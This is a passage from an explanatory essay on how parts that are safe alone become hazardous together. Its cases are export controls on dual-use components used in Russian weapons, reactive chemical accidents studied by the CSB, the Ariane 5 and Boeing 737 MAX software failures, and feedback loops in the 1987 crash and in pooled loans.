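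Buyers can look for items just outside a control list, however long it is. Governments therefore also adopted catch-all controls, which cover any item, listed or not, if its intended use is dangerous. The United States announced such a rule in December 1990, Germany followed in 1991, and a common European rule took effect in 1995.

Short control lists were only part of the problem with Iraq. Between 1985 and 1990, when the US government favoured Iraq over Iran, the Commerce Department approved 771 licences for dual-use exports to the country. British ministers let the engineering firm Matrix Churchill sell machine tools to Iraq despite intelligence that arms factories would use them. In such cases officials had a fair idea of how the goods would be used together and approved the sales anyway, so a catch-all rule would have made no difference.

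### What the exporter must know

Under the European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, exporters need a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told them it is or may be intended for certain purposes. These include chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, missiles that could carry them, and military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who learns of such a purpose without being told by the authorities must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a purpose.

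The same lathe can therefore need a licence for one customer and not for another. The official now judges the lathe together with its buyer and its purpose, which is much closer to judging a package than judging the lathe alone would be.

But this depends on what the exporter knows. A rule that applied only when sellers knew for certain would give them a reason not to ask, and Watling told the BBC that some exporters of electronics prefer not to ask many questions. US rules deal with this by defining knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability". Officials can infer such awareness when a seller ignores known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A seller who sees no warning signs still has no general duty to check a customer's story.

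Even a conscientious seller will struggle to spot dangerous orders, because they are so rare. Suppose an industry handles a million orders a year for a cheap chip, and 100 of them are for weapons. A very good set of warning signs might flag 90% of the dangerous orders and only 1% of the innocent ones. That would be 90 dangerous orders and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flagged order in a hundred would be for weapons. Somebody would have to investigate them all, and the delays would annoy genuine customers.

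Resale makes parts harder to control. A chip manufacturer sells to a distributor, who sells to a trader in another country, who may sell to a front company. The manufacturer knows what the chip can do and the trader may know who wants it, but the manufacturer's government may have no power over the trader. If a case does come to court, the prosecutor has to prove what the exporter knew at the time.

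### When parts become one item

Export law also has some rules for assembled goods. In the United States, a licence for a complete machine generally covers the normal parts inside it. To prevent exporters from hiding controlled parts inside uncontrolled goods, the European list requires a licence if the controlled part is the "principal element" of the goods and can feasibly be removed.

The United States often uses a share of value to decide whether its export controls cover a foreign product with American parts. The controls usually apply if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of the product's value, or more than 10% for a few destinations, with stricter rules for military parts. Value is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of how much a product depends on a part. A navigation chip may make up a tiny fraction of a missile's price, but the missile may miss its target without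 it.

These rules all concern parts that are already in one object. If a buyer orders ten harmless parts from ten sellers and assembles them at home, none of the sales includes such an object, so the rules don't apply. The catch-all control might still apply, but only if a seller or an official learns what the parts are for.

### Cost and delay

Defenders of component controls reply that imperfect controls can still be worthwhile because they make weapons slower and more expensive to build. There is decent evidence for this. The Constitution Protection Bureau's *Western Sanctions Cause Significant Losses for Russia’s Economy* (2026) cites internal Russian estimates that the country spent an extra $130 billion on sanctioned Western goods between 2022 and 2025. The figure covers all kinds of goods, so arms factories paid only part of it. It also leaves out cases where Russia found no substitute.

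Sanctions may also lower the quality of weapons. *The Russian arms industry and sanctions between resilience and degradation* (Facon, 2026) describes a scenario of slow decline in which foreign parts cost more and are sometimes worse, production plans go wrong, and weapons become less reliable. Facon also urges caution in interpreting the negative trends.

Kuzio, in *Russia Sustaining War Machine Despite Western Sanctions*, finds that Russia's arms industry has nonetheless expanded since 2022 by exploiting gaps in the sanctions and buying through other countries. According to the Latvian agency's annual report, Russia launched an average of 85 Shahed long-range attack drones a day at Ukraine in January 2025, and 170 to 190 a day that November. Russia might have launched more without the controls, but they plainly did not have the effect Watling hoped for in 2022.

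Controls on parts are limited partly because higher prices hardly matter when the parts are cheap. HeraldLIVE reports that one Kh-101 cruise missile contained 31 foreign components. If each normally cost $10 and smuggling made them ten times as expensive, the total would rise from $310 to $3,100, which is trivial for a cruise missile. To work, a control on such parts has to cause delays, poor quality or shortages.

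A part can run short only if it is hard to replace. Apostrophe (2025) reported Ukrainian findings that the Shahed's protection against jamming had become almost independent of American components, and that most of the parts in one of its antennas were Chinese. Ballistic missiles may be more vulnerable to shortages. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* describes an analysis by NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, of the navigation system in Russia's Iskander missile. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 32 chips, but the US chips, 78% of the total, performed important functions such as signal processing. Russia had been more successful at replacing simpler parts. B4Ukraine therefore argues for concentrating on the components essential to particular weapons instead of trying to stop all flows of electronics.

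Narrow efforts to control parts have had some success. Vlasiuk said that one Dutch company's parts disappeared from Shaheds after Ukraine worked with manufacturers and police in partner countries. Such a target is harder to find in a hobby drone because so many firms make its parts. Two of the Islamic State's orders failed, but for reasons that had little to do with any list of controlled goods. An American or Canadian seller cancelled one sale because the delivery address did not match the buyer's payment account, and the Turkish authorities held the other order and sent it back.

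## Parts whose hazard depends on their surroundings: chemicals and reused software

Export officials look for buyers who intend harm, but in most industrial accidents nobody does, and every part is there for a good reason. These accidents often start when someone moves a part to a place where its old safety record no longer applies.

Let R(x, s) be the risk from a part x in a setting s, which includes the temperature, the neighbouring parts and the people in charge. An assessor who rates x after testing it has measured R(x, s₀), where s₀ is the test setting. The rating is a good guide to other settings only if R(x, s) stays about the same as s changes. This is roughly true of some hazards, such as the toxicity of arsenic. But when R(x, s) is near zero in the test and large in use, the hazard comes from the combination of the part and its setting. If the setting is harmless without the part,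 nearly all of this risk is an interaction effect.

### A study of 167 chemical accidents

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules or fines. Its 2002 report, *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, examined 167 serious accidents between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Forty-eight of these accidents killed a total of 108 people, or about five people a year.

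Investigators searched more than 40 databases, journals and news sources for sudden events with a sharp rise in temperature, pressure or gas. They kept those that killed or injured someone, did serious damage, polluted the surroundings, or forced neighbours to leave or stay indoors. They excluded ordinary fires and events in transport or at laboratories, mines, explosives factories and military sites.

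The collection is far from complete. When the CSB released the raw records in *Incident Data* (2003), it called the tally "almost certainly an underestimate", because smaller accidents and near misses were hard to find. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, had 70% of the accidents in its own files but had not labelled any of them as reactive. The CSB therefore drew no conclusions about rates or trends. It had information on causes for only 37 of the accidents, so its figures on causes are much weaker than its figures on which chemicals were involved.

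Incompatible substances, which react violently when they touch, accounted for 36% of the accidents. Another 35% were runaway reactions, which produce heat faster than the equipment can remove it, and 10% involved materials that decompose when heated or struck. The type was unknown for the remaining 19%. If the unknown cases are excluded, the share for incompatible substances is 44%.

One such accident happened in June 1999 at a leather company in Whitehall, Michigan. A truck driver arrived during the night shift to deliver a chemical solution. The shift supervisor had only ever received one chemical on that shift, which the staff called "pickle acid", and assumed that this was more of it. The driver unloaded the solution into the pickle acid tank, and the mixture gave off a toxic gas that killed him. OSHA's list of highly hazardous chemicals included neither substance. An assessor would have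 had to know what the night shift usually received to see the danger.

Whether a reaction runs away also depends on its surroundings, even with a single chemical. A reaction that stays cool in a flask can run away in a tank, because the heat a batch produces grows with its volume, while the heat it can lose grows only with its surface area. A vessel ten times as wide, with the same shape, holds a thousand times as much material but has only a hundred times the surface, so each kilogram has a tenth as much surface to cool through.

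### What the rules covered

OSHA's 1992 process safety rule requires companies that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical to run a safety programme with 14 elements, including an analysis of what could go wrong. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with a similar rule to protect the public. The EPA's list covers toxic and flammable substances, but no substance is listed for its reactivity.

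By the CSB's count, 50% of the 167 accidents involved chemicals that the OSHA rule did not cover, and 30% involved chemicals that it did. For the EPA rule, the figures were 60% and 20%. The board could not classify the remaining 20% in either case.

These shares are weaker evidence against the lists than they look. Many of the accidents happened before the rules existed. The board usually knew a chemical's name but not always how much of it the plant had, so it sometimes could not tell whether the rule applied to the process. Even a perfect list would leave mostly unlisted chemicals in the accident record, because companies would have prevented the accidents involving listed ones. And 30% is a high share for 131 chemicals and a class of flammable substances, when industry commonly uses thousands of chemicals. OSHA had evidently picked out some dangerous chemicals, but it had left out most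 of what people needed to watch for.

A chemical on OSHA's list could still cause a fatal accident. In February 1999, an explosion of one such chemical at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania killed five people. Its hazard was known, but the company had not evaluated it properly while developing the process.

The way OSHA chose its reactive chemicals explains much of the gap. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes safety standards, scores chemicals from 0 to 4 for instability. OSHA took the association's 1975 edition and listed the 38 chemicals with a score of 3 or 4. But the association had devised the scores for emergency crews. They describe how unstable a pure substance is in ordinary storage and do not cover its reactions with other substances, except water. Only about 10% of the accidents involved a chemical with a score of 3 or 4. In 21% the score was 0, meaning that the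 substance is normally stable even in a fire, and in 36% the chemical had no published score. The association itself told the CSB that its scores were not enough to decide what a regulator should list.

The explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey in April 1995 shows how a dangerous mixture could be left off such a list. Workers were blending two powders with scores of 1 and 2, neither of which OSHA had listed. Water got into the blender, probably through a mechanical fault, and the fire and explosion killed five workers. The company that ordered the blend had scored the finished mixture 3 on its own safety sheet. The mixture was dangerous enough to list by OSHA's usual standard, but OSHA had listed only single chemicals.

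### Why regulators kept lists

The CSB concluded that lists of chemicals are an inadequate way to regulate reactive hazards. It wanted regulators and companies to consider "combinations of chemicals and process-specific conditions" as well as the properties of single substances.

A longer list of hazardous chemicals could not cover the dangers of combining them, because n chemicals form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. The 325 chemicals in the fire association's standard form 52,650 pairs, and the more than 200,000 in national and international regulations form about 20 billion, even without accounting for temperature or concentration. But a plant with 20 chemicals has only 190 pairs, which its chemists can put in a table. Seven of the nine companies that the CSB surveyed used such tables. Most of the tables covered only pairs, so they would have missed a reaction that needs three substances.

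The people at the plant are therefore much better placed than a national regulator to find dangerous combinations. They also seldom need new science, because more than 90% of the accidents involved hazards already described in the published literature.

Regulators still had reasonable grounds for keeping lists, because a manager can compare a list with the stock in the warehouse and know whether the rule applies. The CSB's alternatives were harder to use. OSHA could cover any substance or mixture that releases more than a certain amount of heat, or any process that a hazard analysis shows could cause a catastrophe. It could also require a "safety case", a document in which a company explains to the regulator why its plant is safe, as some European countries do. The board acknowledged that the regulating agency would need its own experts to judge hazard analyses and safety cases.

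The law limited the EPA as well, because Congress had told it to publish a list of substances. The agency had well-defined criteria for toxicity and flammability, but it could find no inherent property to use as a measure of reactivity. We would expect this if reactivity depends on the setting.

After the Napp explosion, six labour unions asked OSHA to add chemicals with scores of 1 and 2. Two trade associations replied that the proposals would greatly raise costs, especially for small businesses, and bring little benefit. The CSB found that adding every chemical with a score of 1 or more would still have covered fewer than half of the chemicals involved in the accidents. This finding gave some support to the associations' objection, but it was also a reason to change the method.

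OSHA also has a more flexible general duty clause, which requires employers to deal with recognised hazards even when no specific rule covers them. But OSHA must show that the employer or the industry recognised the hazard. This is easiest when an industry standard describes the hazard, and no such standard existed for reactive hazards. OSHA has often used the clause only after an accident.

### Optima Belle and the rules in 2026

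On 8 December 2020, a dryer exploded at the Optima Belle plant in West Virginia, killing one worker and releasing chlorine. The CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) describes how another company, Clearon, had hired Optima Belle through a broker to remove the water from an unlisted compound. Optima Belle used a dryer it already had, which could neither cool the contents quickly nor release enough pressure. Nobody tested the method in a laboratory before the first batch, which weighed over 8,000 pounds. The companies believed that the pure compound would decompose only above 240°C, but in the dryer a runaway reaction had begun by the time the temperature reached 83°C.

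OSHA cited Optima Belle under the general duty clause and fined it $12,288. The company put its property damage at $33.1 million. The CSB argued that if either federal rule had applied, the companies would have had to compile reactivity data, which might have led them to see the danger. This is uncertain because the companies did not consult the useful data already available in public sources and Clearon's own files.

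Since its 2002 study, the CSB had also investigated 11 other accidents involving reactive chemicals that neither rule covered. They killed 28 people, 15 of them in one explosion at a fertiliser company in Texas. In its announcement, the board called the lack of coverage a "glaring gap", and it again asked OSHA and the EPA to widen their rules.

OSHA asked the public in 2013 for information on possible changes to its rule and has collected data on reactive accidents since 2014, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. But in September 2025 it moved the revision to its "long-term actions", as J. J. Keller's *OSHA releases long-awaited Spring 2025 regulatory agenda* (2025) reports. The revision is still on that list, according to Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026*, so OSHA expects to take no new regulatory action on it for at least 12 months.

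In February 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind or modify most of the accident-prevention requirements it had added to its rule in 2024, according to its own summary. The proposal's entry in the federal agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website estimates savings of about $240 million a year and notes that the proposal would not address accidental releases of unlisted substances. In August, Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final version later in the year. The White House has also proposed to cut the CSB's funding on the grounds that it duplicates the work of OSHA and the EPA, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Admin Wants to Close Watchdog on West Virginia's Chemical Disasters* (2026).

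Accidents of this kind still happen. In November 2024 a reactor exploded at Givaudan's caramel food-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, killing two workers. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, reports the CSB's finding that sugar, an ordinary ingredient, had decomposed in the vessel in a runaway reaction. The CSB notes that neither rule covered the factory. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* repeats the board's old recommendations to both agencies.

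In April 2026 two workers died at a West Virginia silver recovery plant that was closing down. The CSB's *Fatal Toxic Hydrogen Sulfide Release at Catalyst Refiners, Inc* (2026) reports that employees were disposing of three leftover chemicals by pumping them into one tank. The plant used all three in its normal operations. The safety sheet for one of them listed the type of chemical added last as incompatible with it. But the plant had no written procedure for the job, and the mixture gave off toxic hydrogen sulfide.

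### The first flight of Ariane 5

Software that has worked for years in one system can fail in another. Engineers can easily overlook this because programs do not burn or corrode. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, veered off course about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began, then broke up and exploded, destroying four scientific satellites. The inquiry board, led by the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

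The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that senses how the rocket is moving and turning and sends the results to the main computer, which steers the rocket. Ariane 5 carried two identical units so that one could take over if the other failed.

Part of the program aligned the unit before launch, and its results had no use after lift-off. On earlier Arianes, engineers had let it keep running for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, they could restart it quickly instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. This had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, apparently because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

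While it ran, the alignment program calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit one, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The number always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the number became too large.

The conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which interpreted it as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, the airflow began to tear off its boosters, and the self-destruct system fired.

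The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, because a healthy spare could take over. If each unit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. But when both run the same program on nearly the same inputs, an error in the program makes both fail, and the chance of losing both is close to one in a thousand.

The engineers had identified seven numbers that could cause an overflow error and protected four of them. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin, so they left those unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Their reasoning was correct for Ariane 4, but the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody had to check whether it still held.

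Before the launch, no one tested the real units, or even just their real software, with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The supplier could have done this on the ground with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable. In the larger simulations of the whole flight control system, engineers replaced the units with a software model, both for practical reasons, such as the difficulty of generating accurate enough signals, and because they considered the units already qualified. The inquiry board thought they could have included almost the entire inertial reference system in these simulations. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with data from the flight, and it failed in the same way.

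### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a modern version of an airliner that first flew in the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

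In October 2018 a faulty reading led MCAS to repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines plane, and 157 people died.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not, and had classified this failure as "major" in normal flight, a middle category of severity. US guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause one. The classification therefore strongly affected whether MCAS could acceptably rely on one sensor. It depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it.

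In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported how Boeing had checked this assumption. Test pilots in a simulator faced a tail surface that moved by itself, but Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault that could cause the movement. A real fault of that kind also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and shook the control column to warn of a stall. The crews of the crashed aircraft had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening.

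The crash rate from this fault is roughly the fault's rate multiplied by the chance that the crew fails to recover. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and crews always recover, there are no crashes. If one crew in ten fails to recover, there is one crash per million hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The NTSB discussed three flights on which MCAS had acted on a false reading, and two of them crashed. On the third, flown in the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, the crew recovered with an additional pilot in the cockpit. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, but enough to reject the assumption that pilots could be relied on to recover.

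The NTSB recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require Boeing to redo such assessments, taking into account all the alerts that a fault could produce. In October 2019, an international review by experts from the FAA, nine other aviation authorities and NASA found that the documents Boeing submitted had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The relevant facts were scattered across documents and groups of people, so few could see how the whole system worked. The review also criticised the rules for modified aircraft, under which regulators concentrate on what has changed, and recommended that they also consider the whole aircraft and its crew.

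In November 2020 the FAA required new software before the MAX could fly passengers again. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. A month later Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to assess how significant design changes affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. In 2024 the FAA issued a broader rule on safety assessments, which it had begun preparing before the crashes. Among other things, the rule requires manufacturers to address hidden faults that would become catastrophic if a second fault occurred.

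### Is safety a property of systems?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of Perrow's critics in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, has argued for decades that safety is a property of whole systems, not of their components. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she gives the example of a valve in a chemical plant. Engineers can measure the valve's reliability, or how often it does what its specification requires, but they can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what it is connected to. A valve that reliably opens at the wrong moment is dangerous, while one that often sticks may be harmless if it sticks shut and the plant stops. Some researchers now make the same argument about AI models.

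Ariane 5 is strong evidence, for a single case, that reliability and safety are different. The rocket was lost because its inertial units did what their specification required, so more testing against that specification would have found nothing wrong.

But the engineers could have exposed the fault without testing a whole rocket, by feeding the right trajectory to one unit on a bench. So even if safety is a property of the system, an assessor can sometimes establish the important facts by testing a component with an accurate description of its new surroundings. This is much cheaper than testing everything together, but it works only if someone can describe the surroundings in advance, which was easy for a planned trajectory.

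The MAX was harder to assess because the surroundings included two pilots under stress. Nobody can specify in advance how a pilot will respond to a shaking control column and conflicting readings, so Boeing had to put pilots in a simulator and give them the right problem. The components were arguably at fault too, since MCAS relied on one sensor and the Lion Air aircraft had a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, which is an ordinary component failure. But relying on one sensor would have been defensible if pilots could always have coped, and Boeing had to look beyond the software to find out whether they could.

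The chemical cases fit the strict form of Leveson's claim less well. Knowing that a substance is toxic or flammable is useful even without knowing its surroundings, and the EPA had little trouble writing criteria for both properties. An inspector with one afternoon in a warehouse gains a great deal from knowing which tanks hold a deadly gas, even though, as Leveson could point out, the gas hurts nobody while it stays in a sound tank.

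Component ratings seem better for identifying hazards than for ruling them out. A score of 4 is a good reason to be careful with a chemical almost anywhere. A score of 0 means only that the substance is stable by itself, and about a fifth of the accidents the CSB studied involved a chemical with that score.

Leveson's claim also leaves open how much of the surroundings to include, because every system is part of a larger one. A plant depends on its suppliers, which depend on truck drivers and the labels on their loads. The accidents suggest starting with whatever has changed since the last assessment, such as a trajectory, a dryer or the range of speeds at which a program may act, and following the effects until they no longer matter. For MCAS, this would have meant tracing the effects of the faulty sensor to the alerts and then to the pilots.

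## Sound financial instruments that fail together

The effects of a change are harder to trace when they feed back into their cause, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Financial markets are full of such feedback loops, because almost every instrument depends on prices and using it almost always changes those prices.

The danger of a loop depends on its gain, g, which is the share of a change that comes back after one trip round. If a price falls by d, the first round of reactions lowers it by a further gd, the second by g²d, and so on. When g is less than 1, the total is

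d + gd + g²d + … = d / (1 − g)

A 10% fall grows to about 11% with a gain of 0.1, and to 20% with a gain of 0.5. With a gain of 1 or more, the sum of the successive falls has no limit, so the fall continues until something breaks the loop. The gain depends on the whole loop, so nobody can find it by examining the parts separately.

### Three instruments in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. Its worst one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. President Reagan asked a group led by the banker Nicholas Brady to investigate, and the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) reported in January. Three financial tools were central to its account, and each did a useful job.

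An index future is a contract whose value follows a share index, such as the S&P 500. It lets an investor buy or sell the whole market in one quick, cheap trade. The main index futures traded in Chicago, while most of the shares in those indexes traded in New York.

Portfolio insurance was a strategy for large investors such as pension funds. A computer model calculated how much of the fund should be in shares at each price level, and that amount fell with the market. Under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20% of its shares after a 10% fall. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures instead, which had nearly the same effect and cost less. Some had no authority to trade their clients' shares.

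Index arbitrage kept prices in the two markets close. When futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, arbitrageurs bought futures, sold shares and profited from the difference. Their trades pushed the two prices back together.

By October 1987 portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, after growing more than fourfold that year. It had also encouraged pension funds to hold more shares, since they expected to be able to sell quickly. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, recall that people in the markets had discussed whether sales by portfolio insurers could cause a meltdown, but nobody could support the worry with numbers and most experts dismissed it.

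The problem was partly the number of insured funds. One fund can sell without disturbing the market, and an assessor could have asked what would happen if a hundred sold at once. But she would have learned only about the futures market in Chicago. To see how the sales would affect New York, she also needed to know about arbitrage.

### How the selling fed on itself

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after bad trade figures and a proposal in Congress to tax corporate takeovers more heavily. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. According to their models, the insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion of shares, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that such sales were coming, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

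Monday's loop, as the task force reconstructed it, had four steps:

1. Prices fall, and the models tell insurers to sell. Over the day they sell futures worth $4 billion, more than 40% of the futures volume if one leaves out the exchange's own market makers.
2. These sales push futures below the value of the shares. Arbitrageurs buy the cheap futures and sell $1.7 billion of shares in New York.
3. Futures become so cheap that some insurers sell shares directly. One institution sells just under $1.1 billion in 13 batches. Direct sales of whole baskets of shares, mostly by insurers, reach $2.3 billion.
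4. Share prices fall further, and the models tell insurers to sell more.

The loop did not run smoothly because many shares had not yet traded in the first hour, and the published indexes still used Friday's prices for them. This made futures look far cheaper than they were. Arbitrageurs sold shares because of this false gap, received less than they expected, and hurried to buy futures. Their buying set off a rally that lasted about an hour.

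Around two o'clock the New York exchange's order system fell behind, and arbitrage slowed. This cut the link in step 2, and share prices recovered briefly. But the arbitrageurs had also been important buyers of futures. Without them, futures dropped to an enormous discount, which frightened people who might have bought shares. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

At 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in its index futures, and the Dow rose 125 points over the next 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after one o'clock, and the Dow lost nearly 100 points in half an hour. This suggests that the futures market was pushing share prices down. However, this happened only once, and several companies were announcing share buybacks at about the same time.

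### One market with two regulators

The task force concluded that the markets for shares, index futures and options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a set price) were economically "one market", but the law treated them as separate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw shares and options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversaw futures.

Portfolio insurers had made a similar mistake. They knew that selling huge amounts of shares quickly would lower the price, but they thought of the futures market as separate, with plenty of buyers. Many of those buyers were arbitrageurs, who could buy futures only as long as they could sell shares. Each market seemed able to absorb large sales because arbitrageurs could pass them on to the other.

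Payments were also split among separate clearinghouses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect cash from those who are losing. On Monday the futures and options clearinghouses demanded $3 billion from their members. A firm that had lost on options and gained the same amount on futures was no worse off overall, but it had to pay its losses that day and wait until the next day for its gains. Neither the clearinghouses nor the banks could see all of a firm's positions, and some banks hesitated to lend. On Tuesday two firms waited until after three o'clock for $1.5 billion that a Chicago clearinghouse owed them. The task force thought the financial system had come close to gridlock and might have fared far worse if the Federal Reserve had not promised that morning to supply cash.

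It recommended that one agency, perhaps the Federal Reserve, take charge of the few matters that affected more than one market: clearing, the deposits traders must put down, trading halts, and information about who was trading where. The SEC and the CFTC would keep everything else, so specialists would still assess the individual markets while one agency was responsible for the connections between them. The exchanges adopted coordinated trading halts in 1988, but the government never put a single agency in charge.

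### Did the loop cause the crash?

The US futures regulator's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (CFTC, 1988) rejected the "cascade theory", in which portfolio insurance and arbitrage trigger further selling by each other and drive prices down. It attributed the crash to "a massive change in investors' perceptions". Arbitrageurs' sales made up only about 6% of New York Stock Exchange volume on 19 October, and in the first half hour one group of mutual funds sold nearly three times as many shares as they did. The portfolio insurers' heaviest selling did not coincide with the steepest falls in futures prices. On 26 October the Dow fell another 157 points, although no arbitrage was reported that day.

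Some of this evidence also fits the task force's account. Both reports found that arbitrage faded after two o'clock, just before the worst of the fall. The CFTC staff concluded from this that arbitrage was not to blame, while the task force argued that losing the link between the markets made the fall worse. The staff's findings are evidence against a four-step loop that ran all day, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that each market had come to rely on the other.

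A bigger difficulty is that a loop between Chicago and New York can't easily explain why prices fell nearly everywhere. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, compared 23 stock markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20% that month. Measured in local currencies, the American fall was the fifth smallest. Several Asian markets dropped sharply before New York opened on the 19th, and markets in countries with computer-directed trading tended to fall less. That last result is weak, because traders in each market watch the others closely, so the 23 markets aren't independent cases.

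Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors*, looked for the cause of the crash in investor psychology. In a survey just after the crash, about half of the institutional investors said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before it. While 5.5% used portfolio insurance, 10.2% had some policy of selling when prices fell. Shiller saw portfolio insurance as a more professional version of this old habit. That may be right, but counting investors understates the influence of a few very large ones. Three portfolio insurers sold $2.8 billion of futures on the Monday of the crash.

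Much of the remaining argument is about the gain of the loop. A 10% fall in prices called for selling $12 billion of the $60 billion of insured shares. Economists at the time usually held that selling 1% of a market's shares lowers the price by at most 1%. American shares were worth about $2.2 trillion, so $12 billion of sales would lower prices by roughly half a percentage point. The gain would be about 0.05, and a 10% fall would end below 11%. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, defended it with this kind of argument, asking how the sale of one share in every 500 could cause a 20% drop.

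Kyle, who had worked for the task force, and Obizhaeva got a very different answer. They started with about 400,000 large orders for individual shares between 2001 and 2005. They argued that an order's effect depends on how fast a market trades, and that the market as a whole runs about 225 times faster than the market for one of the smaller S&P 500 companies. By this reasoning, selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of the daily volume in that company's shares every day for 225 days. Their formula implies that the insurers' sales of $13.75 billion over four days lowered prices by about 17%, compared with a conventional estimate of 0.6% and an actual fall of 32%.

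If their formula is right, $12 billion of sales would lower prices by about 15%, and the gain would be around 1.5. A loop with a gain above 1 cannot settle down by itself, so it could have stopped only because the insurers sold less than their models required, which they did. The task force estimated that the models required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion, and the CFTC found that many firms abandoned their plans or cut them back. But the formula has an uneven record. For the last week of October 1929, it gives a fall of 46%, while the actual fall was 25%.

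Later prices offer a rougher guide. The Dow fell from about 2,500 to 1,738 in four trading days, and by late 1987 it had settled between 1,900 and 2,000. Between a fifth and a third of the loss was therefore temporary, and forced selling explains that part better than the rest. The lasting part looks more like a change of opinion about what shares were worth, as the foreign evidence also suggests. The SEC, quoted by Shiller, seems about right in concluding that strategies involving futures were not the sole cause but were "a significant factor in accelerating and exacerbating the declines".

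### Loans that default together

Parts can also fail together without affecting one another if they depend on the same outside condition. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how such a shared dependence undermined the securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

Banks made these securities by pooling loans and selling claims on the pool, called tranches, in order of priority. Suppose a pool holds two loans, each of which pays $1 or, with probability 10%, nothing. The junior claim bears the first loss, so it fails if either loan defaults. The senior claim fails only if both do. How safe the senior claim is depends on something that neither loan's file contains:

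| | Loans default independently | Loans always default together |
|---|---|---|
| Junior claim fails | 19% | 10% |
| Senior claim fails | 1% | 10% |

The loans themselves are the same in both columns, and so is the expected loss on the pool, 20 cents. Only the division of the loss has changed. If p is each loan's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between defaults (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always come together), the senior claim fails with probability

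p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 10%, a correlation of 0.1 instead of zero raises this probability from 1% to 1.9%, so a small mistake about the correlation nearly doubles the risk of the claim that was supposed to be safe.

Larger pools make such mistakes worse. Suppose three loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior claim on them fails only if all three default. The claim's risk is 0.1% if the loans are independent, but 10%, a hundred times as much, if they always default together. Mistakes about the loans themselves grow too. If the loans are independent but each one's true chance of default is 20%, the senior claim's risk is 0.8%, eight times the original estimate. Coval and colleagues make the general point that dividing a pool into ranked claims amplifies errors in judging the underlying loans.

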